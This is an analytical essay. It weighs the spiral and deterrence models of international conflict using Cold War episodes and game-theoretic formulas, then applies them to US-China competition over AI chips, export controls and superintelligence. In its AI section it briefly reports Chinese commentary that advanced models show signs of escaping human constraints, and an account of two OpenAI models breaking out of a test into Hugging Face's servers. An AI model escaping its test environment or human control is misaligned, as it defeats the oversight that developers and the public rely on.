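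In the late 1950s, Khrushchev falsely claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. His boasts helped persuade Kennedy to enlarge the American missile program in 1961, and that buildup contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Lebow and Stein find the same pattern between Egypt and Israel. Israel bought new fighters and bombers to discourage an attack, but the purchases convinced President Anwar Sadat of Egypt that the military balance would only get worse for his country, so he attacked sooner, in October 1973.

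They also tested the belief that the Soviet Union became bolder as its nuclear position improved. They estimated the nuclear balance for each period from 1948 to 1985 and asked scholars and former officials to rank Soviet challenges by seriousness. The most serious challenges came around 1948 to 1952 and 1959 to 1962, when the United States was far ahead. A smaller group came between 1979 and 1982, when the two sides were about equal. Soviet behavior was restrained from 1982 to 1985, when some Americans thought the Soviet Union had the advantage.

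Lebow and Stein's comparison is good evidence against the idea that more American warheads meant less Soviet aggression. It is weaker evidence against the deterrence model, in which a rival also judges whether the defender will fight for a particular place. Stalin approved the attack on South Korea even though the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, because he expected the Americans to stay out. The comparison also covers only three periods of Soviet assertiveness.

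Restraint in crises is harder for the spiral model to explain, because under that model fear makes governments more hostile. Jervis observes that Soviet and American leaders were especially afraid during crises, yet neither side pressed the other as hard as it could have. As fighting continued in the Middle East in October 1973, Brezhnev had already ruled out sending Soviet troops to help Egypt when the United States put its forces on alert. The year before, he had watched an exercise that simulated an American attack killing 80 million Soviet citizens. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a launch button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

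Fear of a rival's attack gives a government a reason to arm, and perhaps to strike before the rival does, while fear of war itself gives it a reason to hold back. Jervis's discussion of first strikes can be put in a formula. Let *F* be the value of striking first, *S* the value of being struck first and *P* the value of continued peace. If *q* is the probability that the rival will otherwise attack, striking first is better only when

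*q* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*)

Suppose a government values peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. If it values striking first at −50, it should attack once it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance of being attacked. With second-strike forces on both sides, striking first might be worth −95, and the government would need to be more than 95 percent sure it would be attacked. Jervis adds that governments care about what peace will be like. If a government expects to lose ground in peacetime and values peace at only −20, the thresholds fall to about 38 and 94 percent. A declining power is then much readier to strike first if striking first is worth −50, but hardly any readier if it is worth −95.

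Real fear of an American attack in 1983 could therefore have produced an alert without bringing Soviet leaders close to launching their missiles. However, the formula assumes that leaders decide deliberately, so it does not cover a false warning or a local commander who acts without permission.

Jervis argues that some danger of a crisis getting out of control keeps leaders careful. If they believed this could not happen, they would feel freer to start a crisis or to take larger risks during one. But fear of war did much less to limit the arsenals, because ordering another missile in peacetime carried little immediate risk of war. A leader could be very cautious in a crisis and still approve more weapons.

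## Did pressure or reassurance end the confrontation?

After 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev began giving up weapons the Soviet Union had built up over decades, often before the United States had offered anything in return. The years from 1985 to 1991 are therefore the closest thing to a test of the two models' advice. Supporters of the spiral model can point out that peace followed a long series of concessions, but supporters of the deterrence model can answer that the Soviet side made most of them, after a large American buildup.

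### An arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, the psychologist who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception, thought the same process could work in reverse. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes a talk in which he argued that the great powers' habit of responding to each other's military moves was a reason for hope, because they might also answer concessions with concessions. In a book published the next year, he called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT).

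Under GRIT, a state publicly announces a small concession, invites a reply without requiring one, and then makes the concession. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists Osgood's other rules. The concessions should be unpredictable to the rival and cover many fields, including science, trade and law as well as arms. The state should keep making them for a considerable time, even if the rival does nothing or causes trouble elsewhere. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step has to be small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

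President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did. Five days later Khrushchev said he would halt production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month and in August signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. But neither government gave up anything that limited its later choices, and the exchange stalled by autumn, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he first heard of GRIT many years later.

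GRIT also works only if the rival wants the outcome. In May 1955 the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that Washington did not want an agreement at the time.

Nicholas Wheeler also objects that a rival may behave well over small matters but cheat when more is at stake, because it then has more to gain. Sarah Bidgood (2021) cites this objection in an article recommending GRIT to the United States and Russia.

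### How costly must a gesture be?

In Kydd's (2000) model, a gesture reassures only if an expansionist state would lose too much by imitating it, but a frightened security seeker would still risk it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for the state | If it is a security seeker | If it is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
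| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperative rival | 1 | 2 |
| Its rival exploits it | −1 | −1 |
| Neither side cooperates | 0 | 0 |

The two states play two rounds, and the stakes in the first are a fraction *a* of those in the second. Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other is a security seeker. With these payoffs, a security seeker will cooperate in the second round only if it thinks that chance is at least 50 percent, so without some gesture the two will compete.

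Now suppose that cooperating in the first round would convince a security seeker to cooperate in the second. An expansionist state that cooperates in the first round to imitate a security seeker gives up *a* in that round, whichever kind of rival it faces. It gains 2 in the second round if the rival is a security seeker, for an average gain of 0.4. The expansionist state therefore loses overall by imitating if *a* is more than 0.4.

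A security seeker loses less on average by making the gesture. In the first round it gains *a* if the rival is also a security seeker and loses *a* if not, for an average loss of 0.6*a*. Its average gain in the second round is again 0.4, so the gesture is worth making if *a* is less than about 0.67. Any gesture worth between 40 and 67 percent of the later stakes will distinguish the two kinds of state.

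If *t* is the initial level of trust, this range runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). A suitable gesture exists however low *t* is, which is why Kydd concluded that two security seekers can always reassure each other. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. When trust is 10 percent, the gesture must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the later stakes, and a government that misjudges its rival's suspicion could easily choose a gesture outside that range.

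Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. Gestures of intermediate cost built the most trust, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much weaker than in his model. Players still competed fairly often when both had a security seeker's payoffs, and low initial trust was a bigger obstacle than the model predicted.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev's first major gesture was a moratorium on nuclear testing, which carried little risk for the Soviet Union. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he invited the United States to join. He extended it several times, and Soviet tests did not resume until February 1987. The Reagan administration refused to join and dismissed the offer as propaganda. In Kydd's terms this was a reasonable response, because even an expansionist state could safely pause testing if it had a large, well-tested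 arsenal and was free to resume at any time.

Inspection was harder to dismiss. Soviet governments had long refused it as a cover for spying, and American presidents had distrusted them for refusing. After Khrushchev announced a large troop cut in 1960, Eisenhower worried that there might be "one lie out of twelve truths", according to Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*. In September 1986 Gorbachev's government agreed at Stockholm to let foreign officers inspect military activities on Soviet soil. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further, requiring both sides to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers and allowing each to send inspectors to check. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986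 and the Soviet Road to INF*, count the Oka among the advanced systems it sacrificed.

Inspection signaled that Soviet intentions were good, and it also reduced what the United States would lose if they were not. Washington could therefore cooperate while it was still suspicious.

Ronald Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in May 1988 whether he still considered it an evil empire, he said no. Bowen dates the change to 1987, after several meetings with Gorbachev, which fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders rely on personal impressions. Reagan's officials were more cautious. A presidential directive in April 1988 warned against "exaggerated expectations", and on 1 December the intelligence agencies wrote that Gorbachev's reforms had not yet changed the basic elements of Soviet defense policy.

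Six days later Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for an agreement. He promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for river crossings and assault landings. An army would need these forces to attack Western Europe. Douglas MacEachin, who directed the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that anyone who had predicted such a cut a week earlier would have been told they were "crazy". His analysts had struggled to get others to consider that a cut even a tenth as large was possible.

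The cut was also politically dangerous for Gorbachev. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed unilateral reductions, as did much of the Politburo. Gorbachev won the leadership's approval for the general plan by leaving out the numbers. Bowen argues that this kind of risk makes foreign governments believe a signal. American officials did conclude that Gorbachev was sincere, but the same evidence made them worry that his generals would remove him.

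Kydd's model leaves out the risk that a government will be replaced after it makes a conciliatory gesture, because the player that makes the gesture always plays the next round too. Suppose an official in early 1989 was 90 percent sure that Gorbachev's intentions were peaceful but saw a 30 percent chance that hard-liners would soon replace him. That official should have been only 63 percent confident of dealing with a peaceful Soviet government a few years later. Hard-liners did try to seize power in August 1991, but failed within three days.

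The new president, George H. W. Bush, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Reagan had trusted Gorbachev too much. On 22 January 1989 Scowcroft said that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance" and had chosen a peace offensive as the best way to do it. In February, Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union still had a powerful military machine serving objectives that often conflicted with American ones. That same month the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. The invasion had changed Jimmy Carter's opinion of Soviet goals, but the withdrawal did not change Bush's as much. An expansionist state might have abandoned a war it was losing, as might a state that sought only security.

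On 12 May Bush said in a speech in Texas that Moscow could not just declare a new relationship but had to earn it. A directive he signed in September asked for changes in Soviet forces and institutions that a later government could reverse only at great cost. That demand is close to what Kydd's model would recommend, and it also addressed the worry about Gorbachev's successors. By October the intelligence agencies had confirmed that the promised withdrawals from Eastern Europe were under way and would significantly reduce the combat power of Soviet forces there. They added that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense. Bowen notes that skeptics could now explain the cuts without assuming good intentions, either as forced by the economy or as a way to modernize the army. John Foster Dulles had explained Khrushchev's troop cut of 1956 in much the same way.

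Events in Eastern Europe did more to change Bush's mind. Poland held partly free elections in June 1989 and had a non-Communist prime minister by August. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. An expansionist government might cut an army it could not afford, but it would be very unlikely to give up the buffer that Stalin had built and two of his successors had defended with tanks. Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta in early December. According to American Diplomacy's *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (2024), a recollection by the American ambassador in Moscow, Gorbachev promised not to intervene against political change in Eastern Europe and Bush promised not to "take advantage" of Soviet restraint. Bowen finds that Bush began to revise his view of Soviet intentions only at this meeting.

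Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, compared the dates on which senior American officials changed their assessments with changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics. Their belief that the Cold War was ending followed the domestic changes most closely. They became convinced once they thought that Gorbachev held liberal values and that new Soviet institutions would probably protect those values. If Haas is right, contested elections and a freer press reassured Washington more than the removal of tanks did. Such reforms are also safer than removing tanks for a state that fears attack, because they do not make it easier to attack.

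### The case for pressure

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that Gorbachev had little choice. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before he took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, even by CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. Britain had fallen behind Germany slightly more slowly before the First World War, and this was enough to alarm British leaders and change Britain's foreign policy.

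The confrontation also placed a much heavier burden on the Soviet economy than on the American one. Defense consumed 15 to 20 percent of the Soviet economy, at least four times the American share. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising, while the goods the Soviet Union received in return were often too poor to sell elsewhere. Soviet commanders expected the next generation of weapons to depend on electronics, but in 1987 Soviet factories made only 51,000 personal computers, while American factories made more than eight million. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

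Brooks and Wohlforth find signs of retrenchment before Gorbachev. In 1980 and 1981 Brezhnev and his colleagues privately ruled out sending troops to suppress the Solidarity movement in Poland, an intervention they considered beyond Soviet means. In 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders about controlling military spending.

This argument is about economic decline and does not depend on Reagan's arms buildup. Others give the buildup much more credit. *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev* summarizes the dispute. Peter Schweizer's *Victory* attributes the Soviet collapse directly to the Reagan administration's pressure, while the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argues in *The Great Transition* that Western pressure prolonged both the Cold War and the Soviet government. Richard Pipes, a historian and former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, criticized Garthoff's book in a 1995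 article subtitled "The Hard-Liners Had It Right".

According to budget figures, Soviet weapons purchases did not rise sharply in response to Reagan's buildup. The strongest version of the pressure argument, that the United States bankrupted the Soviet Union by drawing it into a spending contest, is therefore wrong. The buildup could still have mattered by leading Soviet leaders to expect higher costs in the future, as Gorbachev's remark of October 1986 suggests.

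The timing does not settle the question either, because both explanations would lead one to expect a change in the mid-1980s. Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all faced the American buildup without making concessions like Gorbachev's, which suggests that the change of leader was decisive. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that leaders need several years to recognize a lasting decline and usually try familiar remedies before radical ones.

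The hard-liners are more useful evidence, because they saw the same decline but had little sympathy for Gorbachev's ideas. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who later joined the attempted coup, agreed that the United States had made a technological leap. But people who agreed on the problem could still disagree about the remedy. General Makhmut Gareev recalled that military planners had proposed a crash program in microelectronics, modeled on the earlier effort to build nuclear weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth think a stagnant economy could hardly have supported such a program. Even so, a different leader might have tried it, or cut spending while keeping control of Eastern Europe.

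Decline could also have made the Soviet Union more dangerous, since a state that expects to weaken has a reason to fight early. Brooks and Wohlforth note that nuclear weapons made retrenchment easier for Soviet leaders to accept by giving them a margin of safety. Gorbachev could give up tanks and allies without exposing Moscow to invasion. Pressure worked in conditions where the Soviet Union could lose the competition and still, as far as anyone could foresee in 1988, keep its basic security.

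Pressure also made Gorbachev's signals harder to read, because an expansionist state in economic trouble might cut its forces too. In an earlier example, a deep unilateral cut lowered the probability of expansionism from 50 to 9 percent. If an economic crisis would lead 60 percent of expansionists and 90 percent of security seekers to make the cut, the probability falls only to 40 percent. Scowcroft's doubts in early 1989 were therefore reasonable, even though they proved mistaken.

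Suri's (2002) survey of the scholarship, *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, concludes that a persuasive explanation needs both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them. That seems right, because Soviet decline explains why any leader in 1985 would have wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but it explains much less well why Gorbachev gave up Eastern Europe without using force.

### Who reassured whom

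According to the spiral model, the United States should have conciliated a frightened Soviet Union. Washington did little of this before 1989, so the end of the Cold War is a poor test of that advice. Most of the reassurance came from Moscow. In *Reply*, Collins (1999) likens Gorbachev's arms policy to Osgood's GRIT strategy, though Gorbachev may not have been following it consciously. But Osgood wanted each concession to depend on the rival's response to the last, while Gorbachev's concessions grew even when the response was disappointing. Collins finds that the Reagan administration accepted them without reciprocating and credited its own toughness.

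American revisionists go further, arguing in Jervis's summary that the United States answered each Soviet concession by demanding more, until first the Soviet bloc and then the Soviet Union dissolved. A Soviet hard-liner could have explained this with the deterrence model, saying that Soviet weakness encouraged the United States. The comparison has limits, since most of the demands came from the peoples of Eastern Europe and the Soviet republics. Even so, concessions can end a rival's fear and still leave the state that makes them much weaker.

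In Jervis's view, the Cold War could not really end until the Soviet Union had changed fundamentally, although earlier periods of détente had been possible without such a change. Gorbachev gave up the idea that international politics was a form of class struggle, and with it the expectation that Communism had to spread. The two sides could then agree on a status quo.

If Jervis is right, Gorbachev's success is evidence that a government which has become a security seeker can eventually convince a very suspicious rival, but it does not show that American concessions would have satisfied Stalin or Brezhnev, who had different aims. Supporters of pressure cannot easily apply the case to earlier decades either. The Soviet economy was growing fast in the 1950s, so a Western buildup then would not have faced a government that believed it was losing.

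Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut is the earlier episode most like Gorbachev's. CIA director Allen Dulles read it accurately as a sign that Khrushchev meant to rely on missiles and had ruled out general war as a deliberate policy. But Bowen finds that the Eisenhower administration hardly discussed making a gesture in return, so nobody found out how Khrushchev would have responded to one.

The United States made its own large unilateral gesture only at the very end. On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. He invited Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, on 5 October. Bidgood counts Bush, with Kennedy, as a president who used GRIT, but by then Bush was less afraid of Soviet strength than of what might happen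 to the weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart.

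## Which model fits US-China competition in AI?

Soviet records eventually helped historians judge what Stalin and Gorbachev had wanted. China's current leaders have not opened such records, so anyone judging their aims in artificial intelligence (AI) has to rely on public statements, military purchases and how each side has responded to the other's moves.

At a House hearing in June 2025, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, described two races with China, one for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge and the other toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government can want better drones and factories without believing that superintelligence is near, so evidence that China is competing in the first race is weak evidence that it has entered the second.

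### Do the conditions for a security dilemma hold?

It is harder to tell military AI from civilian AI than it was to identify most Cold War weapons. The same chips can train a program that translates speech or one that picks targets from drone footage, and the data center looks much the same from a satellite either way. AI is also hard to count. The two superpowers could limit missile launchers in 1972 because each could photograph the other's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI this way, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about which was ahead. Chips are easier to count because few factories make the best ones, but a government that knows how many chips its rival has still can't tell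 what they are for.

Nobody knows yet whether AI will favor attackers. Rendall and colleagues survey fears that AI might help design new biological weapons, find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. The last two would threaten second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence ran them. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before its owner could use it.

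Belief in these dangers could matter even if the dangers aren't real. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will gain a lead in AI as disastrous as being struck first. Under the earlier formula and values for striking first, if both sides had secure second-strike forces, the government would still need to be 93 percent sure of being attacked before it struck. If it thought AI had made a disarming strike possible, it would need to be only 29 percent sure.

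Private companies build most of the leading systems in both countries, but the dilemma persists because each government still has to consider what the other could do with its companies' models. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than state arms makers.

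Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in a 2021 article that the two countries face an ordinary security dilemma and are not in an arms race. He used "arms race" as scholars usually do, for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast because each is reacting to the other. Military spending on AI was far too small to fit that definition, at under 1 percent of the American defense budget by one estimate. He also compared AI to electricity, which armies adopted for many purposes without racing to generate more of it than their rivals. He worried that a military afraid of falling behind might skip testing and field a system that failed, or that machines might speed up combat until people could no longer control it.

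*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found broad agreement with Scharre that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, although it could include a race in military AI. Scharre's spending figures are old, and military budgets for AI and autonomous weapons have grown considerably since then. But the spiral model does not need an arms race in his sense. It needs two governments that frighten each other, and chip controls or trade blacklists can cause that fear without increasing defense budgets.

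### Signs of a spiral

Many people in Washington believe that China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, compared this story with the public record in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) and concluded that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first, and that neither country has kept AI as secret as the atomic bomb once was.

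Much of the promotion of an AI race with China came from American technology companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that ran in *The Washington Post* the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence could be true even if some of its promoters benefit from spreading it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding removes a common reason for believing the claim, but it is weaker evidence that there is no race, because a government racing in secret would say little about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of governments racing in secret would stay silent, as would 95 percent of governments not racing. Silence would then lower the probability of a secret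 race from an initial 50 percent to only 42 percent. The absence of enormous new data centers would be better evidence, but US restrictions on the chips China would need to fill them could also explain it.

Those restrictions are the clearest case of the two governments responding to each other. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the administration restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them.

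In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of October the two governments suspended their new measures for a year.

This exchange looks like a spiral until its last step. A Chinese official could just as well see that step as support for the deterrence model, since Washington backed down when Beijing stood firm.

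### The chip controls and how each side reads them

The United States has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. In December it agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200 under conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

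If these chip sales were concessions, China's response fits neither model well. Beijing did not become friendlier, as the spiral model would predict, or ask for better chips, as the deterrence model would. In the summer of 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. But the sales were a poor test of conciliation, because Beijing had reason to suspect a trick. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

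On 16 November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw an unusually high risk of diversion. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips abroad. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the rule treats this remote access as an export and gives the companies involved until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access.

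Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five countries. The Commerce Department also formally repealed a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China had already objected. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries a similar statement from the commerce ministry,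 which threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents.

Both ministries therefore treat a measure that Washington calls protective as an attempt to hold China back. The rule's wording gives them some grounds for this, because it covers the training of advanced models in general and so restricts a Chinese chatbot company as well as an arms maker. American officials would answer that they cannot separate the two. In Jervis's terms, each side has trouble telling whether the other's policies, as well as its weapons, are offensive or defensive.

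In a study Hatz cites, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American offer of nuclear control in 1946 because it saw the offer as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead to look just as unfair to its rivals.

American officials also read more into Chinese plans than the plans contain. In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies described a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by that year. That may be a fair inference, because only one country can be the main center. But the agencies interpreted a Chinese ambition as a plan directed against the United States, and Beijing interprets the American chip controls in a similar way.

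Some military programs also followed a rival's move. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Beijing could regard its own forces as defensive and this program as a new threat.

### What Chinese sources say about the danger

In the same week as the new chip rule, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It also warned that military AI leaves commanders less time to decide and that an algorithm's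 error could quickly escalate a conflict.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the essay's language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

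Qing Yuan blames declining trust on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and proposes that governments rebuild it by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Jervis similarly suggested breaking a large bargain into small steps. The proposal is weak evidence of intentions, though, because an expansionist state could share flood forecasts while giving up almost nothing. The essay also leaves out how Chinese conduct might look from Washington. Jervis would expect a frightened government to overlook this, but an expansionist one would also have reason to omit it.

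An earlier commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), blamed the United States more directly. It describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test in July and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong considers loss of control a real risk and sees the incident as an example of what happens when a country pays too little attention to safety.

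Chinese policy has changed as well. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that a government safety framework released in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and that officials are planning a law to cover AI systems from development to use. DeepSeek paid outsiders to test whether its model could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model. These changes are recent, and one analysis of 857 model releases since 2021 found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent.

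Moonshot's decision comes closest to a costly signal, because it gave up an ability that some customers would have wanted. But the signal came from a company, and Beijing could still obtain a hacking model elsewhere. The warnings matter more because they suggest common interests, which the deterrence model assumes are few. A Chinese government that fears losing control of AI shares at least one interest with the United States, even if it is ambitious in other ways.

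Chinese opinion is also divided about superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, an interview, recommends a slow approach because superintelligence might be hard to control. In *China's AI Strategy*, the economist Di expects the American AI bubble to burst, and an introduction to the essay contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence with Beijing's preference for putting AI to practical use. A government that thought its rival was wasting money would have little reason to join the race. Yet jacquesthibs also quotes the Chinese company Zhipu as wanting its next model to be "fully self-training". That goal is at least a step toward what Americans fear, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion may fit Chinese officials better than Chinese companies.

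### Signs that firmness is needed

China's 2019 defense white paper described warfare as moving toward "intelligentized" forms, and the Chinese military has since bought AI for drones, intelligence analysis and electronic warfare. The Georgetown researchers estimated that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment, about as much as the American military. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) adds that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, which could speed up the spread of battle-tested AI.

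These purchases are good evidence of growing capabilities but weak evidence of aims, because a state that feared the American military would want the same things.

Taiwan offers stronger support for the deterrence model. China claims the island, refuses to rule out force, and regularly practices blockades and strikes around it. In December 2025 the Pentagon judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That does not mean China has decided to start one, but drone swarms and faster targeting would be especially useful in an invasion, and an American government that saw China gain them could not assume they were meant only for defense. If Chinese leaders would attack when they expected an easy victory, doubts about American resolve or military strength would make an attack more likely, as the deterrence model warns.

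Chip smuggling is the most concrete charge. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is more power than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Johnson reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington because some of the chips may have gone to China.

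American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. A year later a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, a much broader claim than anything proved in Ding's case.

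Smuggling and theft fit both models, because a country that feared an American monopoly would have as much reason to steal as one that wanted a monopoly for itself. Soviet spies stole atomic secrets while the Soviet Union was an American ally. Smuggling and theft are still evidence for better enforcement. Whatever Beijing wants, people will keep smuggling if they expect to profit and not be caught, and weak penalties lead to more of it.

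Another argument for firmness holds regardless of what Chinese leaders want today. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that superintelligence could give whoever controls it an unmatched strategic advantage. A government that could disarm its rivals at little risk might develop aims it had never seriously considered. Van Evera's warning about concessions that add to a rival's power therefore applies to the most powerful chips, and it is a better reason to withhold them than any claim about Xi's character. China has the same reason to fear an American lead.

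### Washington under the same test

American leaders have been more open about wanting superiority than Chinese ones. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" and quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire human-level AI first.

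If a Chinese leader had said these things, many Americans would take them as proof of expansionism. Washington's defenders can reply that the United States already leads and wants to keep what it has. Jervis summarized American policy in the early Cold War by saying that fear made the United States seek gains, and that could apply again. But the fear is also about losing dominance, which a state can lose and still be secure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that if China gained a decisive advantage, "America's economic and military dominance will evaporate."

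Some American proposals would look expansionist to Beijing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to get well ahead and then negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan seems to require China to do nothing while the United States gains the power to intimidate or overthrow its government. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) already interprets the $500 billion Stargate data center program as an effort to consolidate the American advantage.

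The public evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that China does. Both governments may still want dominance for the same defensive reason. If each believes it can be safe only by leading, they face a deep security dilemma, like the one created by the pursuit of nuclear superiority. Second-strike forces eventually made it safe to be second in that competition. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI, although Fearon's argument about countermeasures gives some reason to hope that it is.

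### Companies, sales and Taiwan

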